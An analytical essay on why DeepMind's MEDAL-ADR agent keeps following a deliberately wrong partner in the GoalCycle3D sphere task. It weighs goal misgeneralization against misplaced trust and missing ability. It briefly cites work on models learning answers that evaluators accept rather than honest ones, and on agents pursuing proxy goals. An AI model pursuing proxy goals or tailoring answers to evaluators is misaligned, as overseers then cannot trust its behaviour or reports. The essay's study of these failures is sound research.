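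The test depends on the number of spheres. With six, there are nine wrong pairs, meaning pairs that are not adjacent in the correct cycle. After a complete round of six wrong moves, three cycles are still possible. With four, there are only two wrong pairs and they share no sphere, so an anti-expert could only move back and forth between two opposite spheres. However, a single penalty is enough to determine the order in that case.

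The agent could have done better without completing the deduction. After the first penalty, at green, it had evidence that red was not one of green's neighbours. Two of the remaining three spheres were correct, so a random choice among them would have gained ⅓ of a point on average (⅔ − ⅓). Following the anti-expert to purple was certain to lose a point. Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to start exploring at roughly this stage.

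The deduction requires memory. At 78 steps a visit, an agent would have to remember its penalties for a little over 300 steps to reach the fourth sphere, and for longer in a world with obstacles. This is well within the 800-step stretches on which the team trained the network's memory.

The size of the test worlds made remembering harder, however, because a round of the spheres takes more steps when they are further apart, and the agent has to retain each piece of information for longer. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent's performance declined gradually as worlds grew, and suggests that larger worlds may need a bigger memory or training on longer stretches. Repeating the anti-expert test in worlds of 20 to 26 metres would remove this extra demand on memory.

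A smaller world would be a fairer test of whether the agent could work out an order from three penalties. But the size of the world can hardly explain why the agent followed its partner to a third sphere. By then it had only one penalty to remember, which it had received on entering the sphere it was about to leave.

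## The case that following became the agent's goal

Shah and colleagues think the agent kept following because it had learned the wrong goal. In their summary, the intended goal is to navigate to rewarding points, and the misgeneralized goal is to imitate the demonstration. They mean less by "goal" than the word suggests, and how much this explains depends on that meaning.

### Two policies with the same training record

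Their model starts from standard machine learning, in which a network with weights θ computes a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. Here, the input is everything the agent has observed so far in an episode, and the output is its next action. Training chooses θ using a scoring function s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well the function does on the training data. If two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on this data but behave differently at test time, which one training produces depends on chance and on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, which make some solutions easier to reach than others.

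In GoalCycle3D, θ₁ could be a policy that visits the spheres in the correct order and uses its partner as a clue to that order, while θ₂ copies whatever its partner does. Both enter the same spheres when the partner is an expert, and both repeat the order from memory when the expert disappears. When the partner is an anti-expert, θ₁ stops copying after a penalty or two, while θ₂ keeps copying.

A toy example in the same paper is easier to inspect, because its whole policy is three numbers. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It gives each flight a score and books the one with the highest:

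score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes paying, flying at night and, most of all, stops. Both times she took the only non-stop flight. The weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive night flights, lead to the same two choices. An assistant with these weights has a perfect training record and then books the worst flight on offer. Alice's dislike of stops settled both choices, so they gave no evidence about her other preferences. Similarly, an expert that is always right gives no evidence about what the agent will do when its partner is wrong.

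In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that training can accept a policy that pursues a proxy goal if the situations that expose it are rare enough. They call a training situation "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall well short on the true one. Let α be the share of such situations in training, and ε the shortfall from the best possible average score that training tolerates. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which training tolerates if α ≤ ε. With a tolerance of 1%, training would accept an agent that always copies its partner even if partners were wrong in 1% of episodes, and in MEDAL-ADR's training they were never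 wrong.

The fit isn't exact, since the expert bot took imperfect routes and copying it perfectly lost a little reward even in training. The theorem also proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

There are some reasons to expect training to produce an agent whose goal is to copy its partner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to learn a proxy for the intended goal when the proxy relies on features the network picks up easily or brings reward more often than the intended goal does. Copying meets both conditions. The attention loss made the partner's position easy for the network to use, and copying earns points long before the agent can work out anything from its penalties.

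*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers some experimental support. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents' choices were mostly coherent, even though training had not constrained them. The researchers gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

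Salient features drove the agents' choices, and preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. By analogy, an agent that learned early to follow might later have learned little from its penalties. But these experiments used small mazes and changed the goal halfway through, whereas MEDAL-ADR's reward never changed.

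### What counts as a capability and as a goal

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. If tuning the flight assistant means changing its three weights, the assistant is capable of always choosing the most expensive flight, because the weights (1, 0, 0) do that. It isn't capable of minimising daytime flights, because it has no feature for them.

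A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as solving the task, which means that the model does the task well in that setting with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

- The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

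Shah and colleagues choose examples using three criteria that are easier to check. One is that the model behaves well in training and then badly in the new setting, without further training. MEDAL-ADR did about as well as an expert when it had one to follow, and far worse than a random policy when it was with the anti-expert. Another is that the model has clear capabilities and visibly keeps them in the new setting. The agent still crossed rough terrain, got around obstacles and kept up with a moving partner.

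The last criterion is an attributable goal, meaning a non-trivial task on which the model scores near-optimally in the new setting. Here that task is copying the partner. The task must be non-trivial because any behaviour is optimal for some task if the task can be defined afterwards. Copying a partner across a 32-metre world full of obstacles is hard, and few policies would do it by accident.

The agent fairly clearly meets these criteria. The formal definition is stricter because it requires the agent to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. It is uncertain whether this agent could have found the order by itself.

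### Imitation as a skill and as a goal

Shah and colleagues list imitation as both this agent's misgeneralized goal and one of its capabilities. This is consistent with their definitions, under which a goal is a capability that the model displays without tuning. But the double listing understates the difference between a skill and a goal. In the ordinary sense, a skill serves some further purpose, and an agent stops using the skill when it no longer serves that purpose.

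During training, copying always helped the agent score points, so nobody could have told whether it was a skill or a goal. With an anti-expert as the partner, copying no longer earns points but is otherwise unchanged. Crossing the terrain still looks like a skill in this test, because the agent does it to get where its partner is going. But the agent keeps copying even without the reward, which suggests that copying had become a goal. This inference assumes that the agent had an alternative to copying and could recognise that it needed one.

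Langosco and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose. Their agent had to collect keys in a maze and use them to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it had no use for the extras. The agent had come to pursue keys, which had only been a means to reward during training.

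*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a way of putting numbers on the distinction. It compares an agent with a random policy and with the best that the agent's own capabilities allow:

goal-directedness = (agent's score − random score) / (best score within its capabilities − random score)

Goal-directedness is measured relative to an agent's skill, so a clumsy agent that does its best gets 1 and a skilled agent that makes no use of its skill gets 0. In the earlier 23-visit illustration, a perfect follower of the anti-expert scored −21, while a player who worked out the order from three penalties scored 17. If the random score is 0 and MEDAL-ADR could have made that deduction, a perfect follower's goal-directedness towards the reward is −21/17, or about −1.2. If the goal is instead to enter the partner's spheres, the same behaviour gets 1.

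### A goal with nothing inside that represents it

Saying that the agent's goal is imitation means that one can predict it well by assuming it is trying to imitate. Shah and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The network doesn't have to represent the goal or want to pursue it.

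Goal misgeneralization differs from mesa-optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself runs a search, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. MEDAL-ADR would be one if its network compared possible routes and picked the one that best matched its partner's. If the network had only learned to steer after its partner, it would not be a mesa-optimizer, but it could still be a case of goal misgeneralization.

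There may be no single goal inside the network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies.

Langosco and colleagues have their own definition, which applies only to reinforcement learning. The agent must earn little reward in the test, and its path must look more like the work of an "agent", which pursues some reward function, than of a "device", which just executes a rule. For a path τ, they compare

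p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over rules d

If p_agent is larger on average, the policy counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule gives the reward functions it most probably pursues. "Agents and Devices" does this calculation for a small grid world. For MEDAL-ADR, the answer would depend heavily on the priors. "Steer towards the other player" is a short rule, so anyone who gives short rules a high prior might class the agent as a device. But that rule doesn't explain how the agent keeps repeating a route after its partner has gone.

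More importantly for this case, Langosco and colleagues have no separate capability condition. If MEDAL-ADR had no means of finding the order without help, they could still count its behaviour as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more loosely than either, for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. The anti-expert case easily qualifies.

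In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same problem arises with MEDAL-ADR, whose behaviour beside the anti-expert fits the goals "stay close to the partner", "repeat the partner's path" and even "lose as many points as possible".

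Further tests rule out some of these candidate goals. The agent earns points when it is with an expert, so it isn't seeking penalties. When a partner that was taking the wrong path left halfway through a recorded episode, the agent continued on that path alone, so it wasn't only trying to stay close. The paper's wording, "imitate demonstration", therefore fits better than "follow the red agent", which Shah and colleagues used in DeepMind's summary. They accept that it may never be possible to narrow the candidates to one, because by their definition a system's goals depend on its setting.

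Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual formal models break down when two agents influence each other's decisions. This hardly applies here, because the partner's policy is fixed in advance and any influence runs almost entirely one way. But GoalCycle3D falls short of the ideal conditions for inferring a goal from behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design its environments, the agent is optimal and generalizes perfectly, and everything is observable. The anti-expert is an example of such design, but the other conditions don't hold for an agent with limited senses and patchy skills.

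### Whether the specification was correct

Shah and colleagues insist that nothing was wrong with the reward. GoalCycle3D's reward is a short program, and it penalised the agent for every wrong sphere in the test just as it had in training. They are less sure about the reward in another of their examples, InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

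However, in Shah and colleagues' own model, the specification is the scoring function that selects among possible policies, and MEDAL-ADR's developers selected on more than reward. They added the attention loss, and they used the CT metric both to steer the curriculum and to choose which saved version of the agent to analyse. The agent that Shah and colleagues wanted, which can explore and work out an order from its penalties, would presumably do so in solo episodes too, and every point it earned there would lower its CT. By this measure θ₁ and θ₂ were not equally good, and the team's selection rule would probably have rejected θ₁.

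Shah and colleagues could answer that CT was never part of the calculation that updates the weights. They mention the attention loss and point out that it includes no explicit reward for following. The four-sphere training run supports them on this point, because that agent had the same kind of attention loss and still became independent of its expert.

They could also say that CT favoured relying on experts, which is different from following every partner. An agent that copied experts, stood still after a few penalties and was helpless alone could have had a CT of 1. So CT did not require the agent to follow an anti-expert, although it did discourage the most useful alternative.

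*Outer vs inner misalignment* offers them another reply. The essay distinguishes failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by inductive biases. No training reward in GoalCycle3D was incorrect, and the attention loss is a fairly clear case of a deliberately added bias.

A broader objection is that the training environment is part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues hold. The essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that an objective is properly aligned only if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. An agent that copies its partner does well with experts and badly with an anti-expert, so by this standard the designers specified the wrong thing when they left bad partners out of training. A critic replied in the comments that training can never include everything that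 happens in deployment, so this standard would count practically every deployment failure as a specification failure. The essay's author later accepted that definitions which treat generalization as a separate problem are also reasonable.

The terminology doesn't help, because two papers link underspecification to different failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* ties it to goal misgeneralization, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it a frequent cause of the opposite category, goal misspecification, and adds that both failures can occur in one system.

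*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws a more useful distinction between the training objective, which scores behaviour, and the training strategy, which also includes how developers choose the training data. The paper proves that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that answers questions honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. Honest answers and acceptable answers earn the same rewards as long as the evaluators are right, much as the partner's order matches the correct order as long as the partner is right.

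In these terms, MEDAL-ADR had a correct objective and an inadequate strategy. That is enough to support Shah and colleagues' claim about the reward. But the case is weaker evidence that a correct reward will produce a copier by itself, because MEDAL-ADR's developers deliberately kept the agent from becoming independent.

### Whether the designers wanted imitation

One could also object that the agent did what its makers hoped for. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* aims for copying with high fidelity and good recall, and calls a CT near 1 the desired behaviour for cultural transmission. The team counted it as a success that the agent always went round the spheres in the direction it had been shown. They also tested the agent with random noise in the expert's movements, which had never happened in training. The agent could still learn and recall the order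 with up to 30% noise, and could follow successfully even at 50%. An agent that quickly abandoned a partner that moved oddly would have done worse on that test.

The formal reply is that the definition takes the intended goal from the scoring function, and the reward was for correct spheres. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they build in), and the revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behaviour). If the designers really wanted the agent to imitate any partner, then its behaviour matched the ideal objective and departed from the design objective. The mismatch would be between what the team wanted and what it rewarded, and it would be odd to call the agent's goal undesired.

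But the team's own paper makes this reading hard to defend. It lists the copying of wrong demonstrations as a limitation "from a safety perspective", and proposes that an agent should learn which experts to learn from and when to explore by itself. It values a high CT because this means the expert has passed on knowledge of how to solve the task. It also presents copying as an efficient way to explore when exploring alone is hard. An agent that copies an anti-expert learns a path that does not solve the task.

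The noise test is compatible with this. A noisy expert moved erratically but still headed for the right spheres, so it was worth following until the noise became too great. A good agent would keep following a noisy expert and stop following an anti-expert, and its main evidence of which one it had was the rewards it received along the way.

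## Two rival explanations: misplaced trust and a missing ability

The agent may have kept copying even though copying wasn't its goal. It may have been seeking reward and wrongly trusting its partner. Or it may have been unable to find the order by itself, so following was all it could do.

### A reward-seeker that trusts its partner

Suppose the agent's only goal is to score points. Every partner it met in training knew the correct order of the spheres and kept to it, so the agent could reasonably have learned that the partner's next sphere is the correct one. It would then follow an anti-expert in order to score.

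Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their method in terms that fit this explanation. They call it memory-based meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can learn within an episode. They say that training gives the network the logic for "approximately Bayes-optimal cultural transmission".

Bayes-optimal has a precise meaning here. Training draws each task from some distribution and favours the policy with the highest average reward:

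average reward = Σ p(task) × (expected reward on that task), summed over tasks

The agent can't directly observe which task it faces. The best possible policy therefore acts as if it took the frequencies of tasks in training as its prior, updated that prior by Bayes' rule during the episode, and then chose the action with the highest expected reward. This prior assigns zero probability to anything that never happened in training.

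A small calculation shows how much depends on that prior. Let e be the prior chance that a partner is always wrong, and d the chance of a penalty on any one visit while following a good partner. Behind a partner that is always wrong, every visit after the first brings a penalty, so a run of k penalties has probability 1. Behind a good partner, if penalties are independent of each other, the same run has probability dᵏ. Bayes' rule then gives

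P(partner is wrong | k penalties) = e / (e + (1 − e)dᵏ)

The table sets d at 0.05 and tries three priors. The values are an illustration, not measurements of MEDAL-ADR.

| Penalties in a row | e = 1% | e = one in a million | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.04% | 0 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 14% | 0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 76% | 0 |

After a penalty in a five-sphere game, the agent should leave its partner once the chance that the partner is wrong, P, passes about 30%. With d at 0.05, following a good partner earns 0.9 points per visit on average, and following a bad one loses a point. The average for following is 0.9(1 − P) − P, or 0.9 − 1.9P. If the agent instead picks at random among the three spheres it has not just come from, it earns ⅓ of a point on average. An agent with a prior of 1% should therefore stay after the first penalty and leave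 after the second.

Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to leave after the first. On these assumptions, leaving then is correct only if at least about 2% of partners are wrong, and nothing in the agent's training indicated that they were.

The column of zeros matches MEDAL-ADR's training, where the scripted expert was never wrong about the order. With e = 0, no number of penalties changes the estimate, so the agent treats each penalty as bad luck and keeps following. A perfect reasoner that had this prior and cared only about points would do what MEDAL-ADR did.

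The value of e must be zero or extremely close to it. An agent that followed its partner through 23 spheres would take 22 penalties. For its suspicion to stay below 50% throughout, e would have to be smaller than about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸. So the agent must have been certain of its partners, not just confident in them, or its network did not represent the possibility of a bad partner at all.

The calculation simplifies the game by assuming that penalties are independent. An agent could also lose a point by joining a good partner partway round, so a single penalty was weaker evidence against a partner than the table suggests, and a second penalty in a row was stronger evidence. Accounting for this would change the nonzero numbers but leave the zeros as they are.

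A more serious problem with relying on the phrase "Bayes-optimal" is that it describes how well a policy does on the tasks it trained on. Once the agent had learned to follow, long runs of penalties behind a visible partner would have been extremely rare in those tasks, so two policies could do equally well in training and respond to such a run very differently. Strictly, if d were also zero, the formula would become 0/0 at the first penalty and Bayes' rule would give no answer. The description by Bhoopchand and colleagues is compatible with an agent that trusts its partner, but it isn't evidence that the agent held any belief about its partner or wanted reward.

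Their analysis of the network's neurons also leaves open whether the agent represents how good its partner is. They found one neuron that tracks whether the expert is present and another that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, and they regard both as part of the summary of an episode that an optimal player needs. If every partner is equally good, that summary doesn't need to include the partner's quality.

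The closest published statement to this explanation is the team's remark that the failure is "unsurprising" after training with near-perfect experts. The team does not argue that the agent was still pursuing reward, so that part is an inference.

### Whether a false belief is a failure of capability

Langosco and colleagues say that, in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to the reward function. From the agent's point of view, its partner is part of the environment, so under this division a mistake about partners would be a failure of the agent's capability rather than a fault in its goal.

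*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to care about the difference. It considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what will happen, and a learned reward model, which rates the outcomes. A better transition model will probably help if the policy fails because its predictions are poor, but if the reward model is biased, better predictions may make things worse, because the policy will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

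In the spheres task, a more accurate picture of partners would lead a trusting agent to abandon the anti-expert, and would help an agent that wanted to copy its partner do so more accurately. MEDAL-ADR's training did not build two separate components like these, so the comparison can only guide what to look for in its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues instead define goal misgeneralization only by what the agent does and what a little tuning could get it to do. A trusting agent copies its partner competently. If slight tuning would also make it sceptical of bad partners and able to find the order without them, it meets every condition of the definition, even if it was trying to earn points the whole time. Someone who accepts the misplaced-trust explanation can therefore still call the behaviour goal misgeneralization, but they have to give up the ordinary meaning of "goal", in which the agent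 followed because it wanted to follow.

### An agent that cannot find the order alone

The other explanation starts with how MEDAL-ADR behaves without a partner. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots an episode in which the expert never appears, and the agent fails to solve the task.

An agent from a different training run did learn to experiment, in easier four-sphere games. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that social learning was not enough by itself to produce this skill, and that the agent needed further reinforcement learning. MEDAL-ADR learned to follow and to remember, but its curriculum was meant to keep it from going on to learn to experiment.

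On this view, MEDAL-ADR followed its partner as a fallback. It could score only by following a visible partner or by repeating an order it had already seen. Neither works with an anti-expert, because following leads to wrong spheres and the only order in the agent's memory is the one the anti-expert has just shown it.

The agent had also learned when to switch from one to the other. The 2022 paper credits expert dropout with teaching agents to recognise when they can use another player's knowledge and when they have to act for themselves. In training, though, the agent had to act alone when the expert disappeared. Shah and colleagues kept the anti-expert visible for the whole episode, so this never happened.

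If this is right, the case does not meet the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' own definition of goal misgeneralization. An agent may run and jump well, but if it can visit the spheres in the correct order only when somebody shows it that order, it lacks a capability it needs when its partner is an anti-expert.

A lot then depends on what "capable" means. Shah and colleagues provisionally define it by how quickly one can tune the model to do a task compared with teaching the task from scratch. The 2022 paper points to fine-tuning as the way to recover experimentation, which suggests that the skill might be within reach. But the definition doesn't settle what counts as teaching from scratch. Agents that trained alone from scratch on five-sphere games never learned to score, so compared with them, almost any amount of tuning that worked would count as quick. If "from scratch" allows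 an expert and a good curriculum, as in the four-sphere run, the tuning would have to be much shorter to qualify.

The missing-ability explanation also has to account for why the agent didn't stand still, which takes no skill and incurs no penalty. In the calculation above, an agent that couldn't explore should stop following its partner once the probability that the partner is wrong passes about 47%, because the expected reward from following is then negative. With a prior of 1%, that happens after the second penalty, which is also when an agent that could explore should leave.

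The supplement by Bhoopchand and colleagues argues that the best policy in a world with other players is at least as good as the best policy in that world without them, because an agent can always ignore the others. By that argument, an agent that can't find the order might gain nothing from an anti-expert, but it shouldn't lose much either. An inability to find the order therefore explains why MEDAL-ADR did not score well, but not why it scored so much worse than an agent moving at random.

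One possible reply is that an agent also has to learn to ignore a visible partner. MEDAL-ADR almost always lost points in training when it did this, so reinforcement learning would have made it less and less likely. The agent could certainly stand still, but it may never have learned to stop following when penalties accumulated. This strengthens the missing-ability explanation but also brings it very close to misplaced trust with e = 0, because an agent that hasn't learned this response behaves just like one that can't doubt its partner.

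The missing-ability explanation of the anti-expert test is an inference from these training results. The team reports that its agent depends on the expert, but attributes the agent's copying of wrong demonstrations to the quality of past experts rather than to this dependence.

### Imitation as a habit

The agent may have had no reason for following its partner, although both explanations so far assume it had one. In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that, in the right environments, faithful imitation can emerge from generic trial-and-error learning in an agent that does not deliberate. They extend this argument to both copying for a practical result and ritual copying, where the aim is to do something in the accepted way.

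Leibo and colleagues also worked at DeepMind and cite the MEDAL-ADR preprint, but their commentary is about imitation in general. Applying it to the anti-expert is an inference.

The idea of habit applies fairly naturally here. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there before. MPO could build up such a response during training. Afterwards, the policy network chooses actions directly, and the critic no longer evaluates whether following is worthwhile. A tendency to follow another player whenever one is in view could persist in such a network without any belief or desire behind it.

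Psychologists test for habits in animals by breaking the link between an action and its payoff and watching whether the action continues. The anti-expert test is similar, but an animal keeps learning during the test, so its habits can fade, whereas MEDAL-ADR's weights were frozen. Any habit stored in those weights would last through all 1,800 steps of the episode unless the network had already learned something that could override it. Persistence is therefore less informative here than it would be in an animal.

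The habit can't be very simple either, since the agent also repeats an order after its partner has gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues think that trial-and-error training can leave an implicit model in a network's memory, even though the algorithm never plans with an explicit one. Leibo and colleagues' point is about the mechanisms needed to produce imitation, and a network with this kind of implicit model may still count as non-deliberative.

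The habit view is a rival to the misplaced trust explanation, because a habit contains no estimate of the partner that penalties could revise. It is less clearly a rival to Shah and colleagues' account, because under their definition a competent habit of copying can count as a goal of copying.

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations can be true at once, since an agent may trust its partner and also be helpless without it. But they predict different behavior in some situations. The predictions below follow from the explanations above. In the missing-ability column, the agent still seeks reward and can stop following when it has a better option.

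| Situation | Copying is the goal | Misplaced trust | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never has a partner | Does little, having nobody to copy | May do well or badly | Fails to find the order |
| The partner turns wrong after the agent has learned the correct order | Keeps copying | Returns to the known order once penalties outweigh its trust | Returns to the known order |
| The agent learns to find orders alone, then meets an anti-expert | Keeps copying | Keeps following until penalties outweigh its trust | Leaves after a penalty or two |
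| The agent has learned that a visible mark identifies bad partners | Copies them anyway | Ignores marked partners | Ignores marked partners, but then scores little |

In the second situation, the agent already has the right order in its memory, so it doesn't need to explore. If it still follows the partner into wrong spheres, an inability to find the order can't be the reason. The third situation would test whether an agent stops following the partner once it has the missing ability. The four-sphere agent that learned to experiment would be a good candidate.

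Absolute trust is harder to distinguish from a goal of copying. If e = 0, penalties never outweigh the agent's trust, so it keeps following in both the second and third situations, as an agent whose goal is to copy would. The mark would help only if the agent could learn what it meant, and an agent that learned this would no longer have e = 0.

The two explanations might be easier to tell apart with a partner that visits the spheres in the right order but takes a long detour between two of them. An agent that seeks points and can already identify the next sphere should go straight to it, while one whose goal is to copy the partner's path should take the detour too.

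Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest a similar experiment. They say they don't know whether their agents memorise a path over the ground or the order of the spheres, and propose moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping their order. A trusting reward-seeker should go to the spheres in their new places, if it remembers the order in a form it can use there, while an agent that copies paths should return to the old places. But an agent whose goal was to copy the order would also go to the new places, so the experiment could rule out only one kind of copying.

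Another test could show whether the penalties affected the agent's choices at all. Shah and colleagues ran a comparable check on an agent that had learned to run to the end of the level in the video game CoinRun instead of going for the coin. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward, which suggested that it had only been hitting the coin by accident on its way. The equivalent here would be to hold MEDAL-ADR's reward input at zero while it plays beside an anti-expert. If it moved as before, the penalties had not affected its choices. That result would be consistent with both absolute trust and habit. An agent that had been weighing its penalties, even while trusting its partner far too much, should follow more readily without them.

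## What the recorded behaviour can and cannot decide

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows the path MEDAL-ADR took in four single episodes that bear directly on why the agent follows. The researchers controlled whether a scripted partner was present and whether its route was correct. In three of the episodes, they changed the partner's behaviour after 900 of the 1,800 steps.

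| Partner in the first half | Partner in the second half | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Fails to solve the task |
| Takes a correct route | Takes a wrong route | Follows the partner throughout |
| Takes a correct route | Gone | Repeats the correct route |
| Takes a wrong route | Gone | Repeats the wrong route |

The team used the plots to illustrate how closely the agent copies, but one episode of each kind is too little evidence to show how often it does so. In the journal version, Bhoopchand and colleagues kept three of the four runs and left out the one in which the partner starts going wrong halfway through, which is the most useful for distinguishing between the explanations. They did not log the data behind the plots, but they marked on them each time the agent entered a wrong sphere and published a video of each episode.

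### When the agent has already seen the right order

If the agent followed a wrong partner only because it didn't know the order, a correct demonstration should be enough to make it stop following. In the run where a correct partner leaves, the agent watched for 900 steps and then continued along the same route alone, which shows that 900 steps can be enough for it to learn the order. At about 78 steps per visit, a partner can go round five spheres twice in that time.

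In the run where the partner switches to an incorrect route, the agent had the same 900 steps of correct demonstration. It then left the correct route and followed its partner. Together, the two runs are evidence against the explanation that the agent simply didn't know the order, because it had just followed the right order for half an episode and could continue it without help in a similar situation.

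Continuing to follow the partner lost many points. Suppose a player makes 23 visits in an episode, and its partner is right for the first 11 and wrong for the remaining 12. A player that always followed the partner would score 11 − 12 = −1. A player that followed it into two wrong spheres and then went back to the remembered order would score 11 − 2 + 10 = 19.

A short rule reproduces all four runs: follow the partner if one is in view, and otherwise repeat the last route a partner showed. With no partner and no route to repeat, an agent using this rule makes no progress, as in the first run. The rule also fits the agent's training. Expert dropout rewarded the agent for using its memory while the expert was hidden. When the expert was visible, memory and following led to the same spheres, so the agent never had to choose between them.

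That weakens the conclusion somewhat, because the agent may have had the order in memory but not learned how to act on it with another player in view. This would still be a missing ability, though a much smaller one than being unable to work out an order from scratch.

The runs are also compatible with an agent that seeks points and infers that the order has changed. In every training episode, the partner was right and the order stayed the same until the episode ended. When the partner leaves the old route, at least one of these conditions no longer holds, and nothing in training indicated which one to stop assuming. An agent that stopped assuming a fixed order would treat the partner's new route as correct and follow it to score points.

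I think the assumption of a changed order explains the first wrong sphere better than the later ones. If the order had changed and the partner knew the new one, following would have kept earning a point per sphere, but the agent received penalties instead. To keep following, it would have had to dismiss the penalties too, which takes the near-absolute trust of the earlier Bayesian calculation. So the assumption can add to an explanation based on misplaced trust but can't replace it.

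A longer episode could show whether the agent still remembers the correct order after following a wrong one. The partner would demonstrate the correct order, switch to a wrong one, and then leave. If the agent went back to the correct order, it had remembered that order even while following its partner's wrong one. If it repeated the wrong order, the second demonstration had replaced the first in its memory. The length would not be an obstacle, since MEDAL-ADR has been run for 3,600 steps at a stretch.

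In the run where a wrong partner leaves halfway through, the agent keeps entering wrong spheres and taking the penalties after the partner has gone. Its failure to respond to the penalties therefore doesn't depend on having another player in view. An agent that trusted the demonstration completely would behave this way, and so would one that had learned to reproduce demonstrations for their own sake. An agent that sought points but couldn't find the correct order should have stopped moving.

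### Whether the agent could do the task without a partner

Shah and colleagues say this agent is capable of traversing the environment and imitating another agent. If its partner is wrong from the start, the agent would also have to work out the correct order from its rewards to meet their capability condition.

Their example with monsters and shields is more convincing on this point. The intended behaviour is to collect apples once the monsters are gone, and the agent that hoards shields does collect some apples, so it plainly has the skill it needs. By contrast, nobody has shown MEDAL-ADR finding the order of five spheres by itself.

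The run without a partner suggests that the agent can't do the task alone, at least with its current weights. One episode is weak evidence, but the rule for selecting the agent also supports this, because it limits the solo score to a fifth of the expert's for any agent that doesn't outscore its expert. If the expert earns 20 points, the limit is 4. A player choosing spheres blindly would earn less than that, so the rule doesn't prove that the agent had no skill. Its real solo score was probably below the limit, because imperfect following and imperfect memory also lower CT.

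MEDAL-ADR failed differently from the agents that had trained alone, which stayed away from the spheres. A plot of one solo episode shows it entering a sphere and later entering the same one again for no reward. It had evidently learned that spheres are worth visiting, which is a large part of what an agent training alone never discovers.

The best evidence that MEDAL-ADR could have learned to experiment comes from the agent in the simple four-sphere world. That agent had the same kind of memory, the same attention loss and the same learning algorithm, and it went from following and remembering to experimenting. So a network of this kind can represent a strategy of testing spheres and drawing conclusions from the results, and reinforcement learning can find that strategy from roughly the point MEDAL-ADR had reached.

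But four spheres are an easier puzzle than five, because a single penalty can reveal the whole order. The simple world was also flat and empty, so the agent could move quickly from one test to the next and had less to remember in between. That agent's success makes it plausible that MEDAL-ADR could learn to experiment, but doesn't show how much training this would take.

The amount of extra training matters because Shah and colleagues count a model as capable only if it can be "quickly tuned" to do the task, but they give no threshold. One percent of MEDAL-ADR's training is about 12 million steps, or about 6,700 episodes, which takes 3 hours at the rate the team reports. If that much practice were enough for the agent to find five-sphere orders on its own, I would say it had the capability. If it took another 300 hours, it would be more natural to say the extra training had taught it a new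 skill.

MEDAL-ADR never trained on four-sphere games, but it follows and remembers well in them. One could approach the question in two steps, first continuing its training on these games without a partner to see how soon it begins to experiment, and then moving it to five spheres.

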